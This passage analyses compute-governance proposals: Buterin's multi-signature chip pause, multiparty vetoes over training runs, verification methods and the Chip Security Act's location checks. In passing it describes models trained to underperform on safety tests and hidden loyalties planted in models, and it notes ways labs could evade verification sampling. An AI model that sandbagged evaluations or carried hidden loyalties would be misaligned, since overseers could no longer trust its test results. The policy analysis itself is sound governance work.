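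Under Vitalik Buterin's proposal, every industrial AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it keep running only if it received three signatures each week from three major international institutions, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not name any chip or customer, so one valid set would work on every chip, and anyone who had it could pass it on. There would be "no practical way to authorize one device" without authorising the rest, according to the original wording quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*. Chips could also be built to require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, which would prevent the signers from secretly giving them to a favoured customer.

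Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, and that safety laws exempt them by default. A lock that treats every chip alike would make such exemptions hard to grant. He also expects the nuisance of weekly signatures to discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

The design prevents signers from favouring or punishing one company, but for the same reason they can't stop only one company's training run. To stop it, they would have to shut down everyone's large clusters, including those serving ordinary customers. A chief executive with a secret plan could reasonably bet that they would not do that over a suspicion about him. If they did, the shutdown would also stop his lab from running a finished model on the locked chips, which a gate on training would not do. Whoever owned the most unlocked chips would gain from the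 pause.

Buterin sees the scheme as a way to gain time. He expects that in five years a laptop will often be able to do what needs a supercomputer today.

### What engineers have built

In April 2026 Ansari found no prototype of multiparty control over training runs and rated its feasibility "speculative", the lowest of four ratings and one step below the single-issuer chip lock. Ansari lists unsolved problems including how to manage the keys and choose the signers, what to do when a signer doesn't respond, and how much delay the approvals would add to starting a run.

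Nobody appears to have announced a prototype since then. The closest later work concerns AI agents that are already trained. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, from October, provides a record of who was accountable but doesn't control access to anything. *Resourced Authority*, from August, is a theoretical model in which a vote releases compute to an agent. The agent gets more as its net support grows, up to a safety ceiling that support can't raise. The model also requires a minimum number of supporters, so a small group can't win just because few people oppose it.

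The cryptography is already used in cryptocurrency wallets that need several signatures to release money. The difficult part is getting 50,000 chips to recognise the run that the signers approved, and stopping the company that owns the chips from removing the check.

### Whether a shared veto spreads power or concentrates it

Sastry and colleagues say the proposal would spread power, because no lone actor could start a run that might harm everyone, but would also concentrate it, because any party with a veto could block a technical advance alone. They warn that well-meant rules giving many parties a veto have often blocked progress, sometimes towards the aims the rules were meant to serve.

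How much a veto is worth to its holder depends on what the signature covers.

| | General rules | Permission for each run | One signature for all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signers decide | What any lab may do | Whether one lab may start or continue a run | Whether large clusters anywhere may operate |
| Can they stop one suspicious run? | Only if it breaks an existing rule | Yes | Only by stopping everyone |
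| Can they favour or punish one lab? | Indirectly, through a slanted rule | Yes | No |
| What one signer can threaten, if all must sign | To block new rules | To idle one lab's cluster | To idle every large cluster |

A signer has the most leverage when each run needs its permission. At the full rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX roughly $100 million a day in rent. If a signer could keep those machines idle for a week, Anthropic would waste about $700 million and lose time to its rivals. In return for a signature, a government could ask for a military contract on its own terms, an auditor for a higher fee, and a foreign state for access to the model. If all three must sign, each can make its own demand. Requiring only two signatures would let the lab do without any one signer, though two of them could still act together.

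General rules are harder to use in this way, because a signer who wants to hurt one lab has to hurt the others too. But a general rule can still affect some parties much more than others. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. Similarly, a rule that slowed TPUs would mostly affect Google. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules. In a seven-of-ten scheme, that means at least four votes. They add that some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate votes too, which could put a lab or its chip supplier among the signers.

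Requiring every signer to agree lets the signer most tolerant of risk limit how strict new rules can be, but it also lets the most cautious signer, or the greediest, block a training run. Someone worried about a lab's leaders would therefore want restrictions to be easy to adopt and dangerous runs to be hard to approve. The leaders would want the reverse, and so might a government that expected to benefit from the lab's work.

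Aarne and Petrie also describe how a signer could exploit the lock. A state that secretly learned how to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign for anyone else and become the only state still able to use its chips freely. They think even the possibility of this could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states. A lab in league with one of the signers could try the same thing against its rivals.

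Aarne and Petrie also consider whether the veto could be an advantage. Frontier AI could affect everyone, so perhaps it should go ahead only if every major stakeholder agrees. They think this would be most practical if the veto covered only chips for research and development, while chips serving hospitals or businesses ran under fixed rules that nobody could withdraw. A signer's threat would then be smaller and more believable, because stopping a training run would no longer interrupt essential services.

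Requiring permission for each run looks like the most useful arrangement if the aim is only to restrain one lab's leaders, but it is also the easiest to abuse. A compromise would let signers refuse only on published grounds, require them to give written reasons, and allow the lab to appeal to a court. Those limits would make extortion harder, but they would also make it harder to refuse a run on a suspicion that fits none of the published grounds. If someone planned to build a hidden loyalty into the model, signers would probably have little more than such a suspicion to go on.

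### What the signers would need to know

Signers who know only the number of chips and the name of the lab can do little more than trust the lab. But full details of a proposed run would include trade secrets valuable to a rival or a foreign state, so Sastry and colleagues want to carefully limit what signers receive. They suggest research into supporting claims about the run with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

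Guarantee processors could provide some of this information. They could certify that a run used fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the exact number. They could also run a safety test without showing the model's weights to the examiners or the questions to the lab. Engineers have built a prototype of such a test on existing hardware. But a lab could train a model to underperform on such tests, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that withstand this a very difficult open problem.

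A hidden loyalty raises the question of what goals the lab trained the model to pursue. Petrie and colleagues think a chip could in principle verify that a lab had trained a model to follow a particular published document, such as a constitution describing its intended behavior. How to do this in practice, especially without exposing the lab's methods, is still an open problem. The receipts could at least include a digital fingerprint of the training data. If an employee came forward later, auditors could use the fingerprint to check whether the lab had shown them the data it used.

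When a claim is too vague for a chip to check, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting the signers' representative read the records in a controlled room, under the lab's supervision, and leave with only what they can remember. An AI inspector might eventually read the records instead and report only its conclusion.

Signers could also check that the lab had done the work it declared by repeating part of it at a data centre that both sides trust, as Scher and Thiergart describe. If the lab saved enough records to repeat any ten minutes of a 58-day run, inspectors could repeat 60 of these periods, chosen at random. They would have about a 95% chance of catching a lab that departed from its declaration in 5% of the run's periods, using less than 1% of the run's compute. The method is better at exposing a large secret run than a small secret change. A lab might need only a few training examples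 to change how a model behaves, and if it hid them in a single ten-minute period, inspectors would have less than a 1% chance of catching it.

### When a signer does not answer

A signer may fail to answer because of a technical fault or a political crisis, or because they want to avoid blame. If silence counts as refusal, a signer can block a run without giving a reason. If it counts as approval, a lab's leaders can get a run approved just by keeping the signer busy or uninformed until the deadline.

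The number of signatures required makes a large difference. Suppose each of Buterin's three institutions failed to sign for one random week a year. Because his design requires all three signatures, the world's large clusters would stop for about three weeks a year. If any two signatures were enough, the clusters would stop only when two institutions missed the same week, which would happen about once in 17 years. But two institutions could then keep the chips running over the third's objection.

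In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every signer must approve new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones if negotiations fail, so no single signer can shut down every chip by refusing to negotiate. However, after all the signers have agreed to stricter rules, a majority could secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in a hidden data centre. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest storing each signer's key in a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures in order and won't issue two that conflict.

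Chips could also fall back on a baseline set of rules when signatures ran out, instead of stopping completely. The baseline would always allow small jobs and the running of models that the signers had already approved as safe. A lab could then keep serving its customers while its training waited, so signers who failed to respond would do less harm to everyone else. But a baseline would have to work almost perfectly from the start, because nobody could reliably force owners to install later corrections. Aarne and Petrie expect the first FlexHEG chips to have no baseline.

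## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location checks

Shared signatures for training runs have only been proposed, but Congress is close to requiring a much simpler control on chips, and no other chip-level control has come as close to becoming American law. The Chip Security Act would make exporters show that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Nvidia has already announced a similar requirement for some of its customers.

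### What the bill requires

Negotiators had not released the final wording by 4 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in June, gives a detailed recent version. It covers chips and computers that American export rules already control and that companies design or market for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors and network switches.

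Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the product. Despite the name, it need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept:

- periodic audits or stock counts at the buyer's site;
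- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still has all its chips and controls them;
- location verification, in which a server at a known place times a chip's replies;
- any other method that Commerce thinks gives enough confidence.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. After notifying Congress, it could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

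The June text adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofenced chip would slow down or stop outside a permitted area. The text also doesn't direct Commerce to require new hardware for location checks or to apply any of the rules to chips in the United States.

Senator Tom Cotton's original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods", which check what kind of job a chip is running, and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), which Huizenga drafted in August 2025, omitted both requirements.

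| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Location verification | A way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted it |
| Study of workload verification | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Study of changing how illicitly acquired chips work | Yes | Not named | Not named |
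| Clause on kill switches and geofencing | No | Yes | Yes |
| If Commerce identifies suitable stronger measures | It must require them | It must require them | It may require them |

The June text still requires Commerce to assess possible improvements within two years, and then every year for three more. Commerce may include any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of exported chips, so it could study workload verification after all.

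The scheme would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

### Timing a reply

In a location check by signal timing, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. The message has to go out and come back, so:

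maximum distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light would allow, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, this makes timing harder to spoof than GPS, whose signals are also too weak to get through a data centre's walls. But a slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. The check also fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's private key and puts it in another device near the landmark.

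The cost of the software itself seems low. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that software-only location verification was feasible and relatively cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could locate chips fairly accurately anywhere in the world. It also quotes Petrie, who once worked on firmware at Intel and doubts that the update would take Nvidia much work.

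In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a more cautious assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*. *Tracking AI Chips* compared the available methods on accuracy, security, and how easily someone could verify the result and repeat the check. It favoured a central system of timed signals, which it found more cost-effective than physical inspections, and recommended only a small number of inspections to follow up suspicious results.

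CSET described the cost of such a system as "feasible but non-trivial". Transformer mentions research suggesting that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. Both can be true because a working system also needs landmarks, records of where each chip should be, and people to investigate. CSET concluded that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

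Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the location-checking method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it would not reveal that someone had moved chips between data centres in the same city.

CSET also recommends that an independent organisation, certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, run the servers, because a chip company would have a conflict of interest. CSET would let companies try different methods before the Bureau decides whether to impose one, and the June text allows this. One permitted method is inspection, which an earlier committee version already described only as "periodic". In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because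 otherwise a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

### From a unanimous committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). In July, senators planned to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chips for China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. China's government called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

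On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the three bills needed to join the defence package, and that leaders expected to release the package within days. Congress still has to pass the package and the president has to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law.

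Scott's committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day. Huang acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said exporters should tag chips "so we can tell what country it goes to". That accurately describes the Chip Security Act's modest aim. The bill gives officials no means of switching a chip off once they know which country it is in.

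### The argument over backdoors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, by Foster's account, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that the company did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

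Foster wants the bill to pass, which is a reason for some caution about his account, but Nvidia's decision later that month to require location software abroad makes the account more credible. The association's objection is also weaker against the June text, because a company that could not measure how long its chips take to reply might still comply through audits or signed statements.

Nvidia publicly objected on grounds of security more than feasibility. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features. Within a week Nvidia answered publicly that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch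 Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia's argument that such features would give hackers a way in.

This is a serious objection to a remote shutdown, and it partly applies to any function that lets an outside server contact a chip. But a chip can answer a timed message without revealing its data or giving the server any control over the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

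That overstates the June wording, which says only that the Act doesn't direct Commerce to require them. A separate clause preserves Commerce's other export enforcement powers, so Commerce might still try to use those to demand a stronger control.

Foreign buyers may not find these distinctions reassuring. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether controls in chips would preserve global trust in American technology. China raised questions about the H20 when the bill was less than three months old and no law required tracking. A chip that an outsider could actually stop would presumably alarm other countries too.

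### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia has taken some steps towards location tracking before Congress has required it. Its free Fleet Intelligence software uses server readings and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are at their authorised sites. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is less than half the number at Colossus 1 alone.

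In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. According to Faisal, the software can track chips for US government audits.

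Nvidia's announcement suggests that a dominant chip company can impose conditions on its customers without a new law. In principle, Nvidia could also demand proof that a customer was not training an unapproved model. If the server readings include how hard each chip is working, they would overlap with the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. There is no public sign that Nvidia plans to use the readings that way, and it would have little commercial reason to, since labs and their cloud companies buy so many of its chips.

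The requirement might also apply to some of the compute an American lab uses. Anthropic, for example, has a deal with Nscale, a British cloud company. If Nscale had to install the software on the chips Anthropic uses, Nvidia would learn that those chips were in the right place.

### What location can and can't do for a veto

Suppose Congress passes the June text, and a lab's chief executive then orders a training run that gives a model a hidden loyalty. The Act doesn't apply to a run in the United States. For a run abroad, Commerce may be able to confirm that the chips are where their owner said they would be, but that would give nobody a reason to object to the run. If the overseas data centre belongs to an American company, the evidence of location could even be a statement from the company itself.

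Commerce could not use the Act to stop the run either. Even a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would keep running at full speed. Commerce could penalise the people responsible and refuse later exports, and the Congressional Budget Office expects it to deny more licences. But a denied licence, like a refusal by a chip factory, affects only chips a company does not yet have.

The record of locations and users would help more. Stopping a lab from moving a training run to another cluster requires knowing which other clusters exist. An up-to-date list of exported chips would make it harder to assemble a large hidden cluster abroad, but it would not help with one in the United States, where American labs have their largest clusters.

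Some people may see the Act as a first step toward a licensing scheme. A chip that can prove its identity to an outside server already has one of the parts such a scheme needs, and Commerce would gain experience checking chips after their sale. Nvidia went from rejecting kill switches in 2025 to requiring location software at some foreign companies in 2026. Commerce's later assessments could recommend further controls.

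Judging by how the text changed, we think the Act is near the limit of what Congress and the industry will now accept. Revisions removed the study of workload verification, made stronger measures optional, and made the exemption for American chips explicit. The unanimous committee vote came after the first of these changes. Supporters and Nvidia both say they don't want kill switches, so anyone who later proposed a chip that stops working without permission would have to win over people who backed the Act on the understanding that it contained no kill switch.

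Commerce could test this judgement by including workload verification in its first assessment of improvements. If the Act became law this December, that assessment would be due by the end of 2028, and Commerce would have up to two more years to require any measures it recommended. Even then, those measures would apply only to chips abroad.
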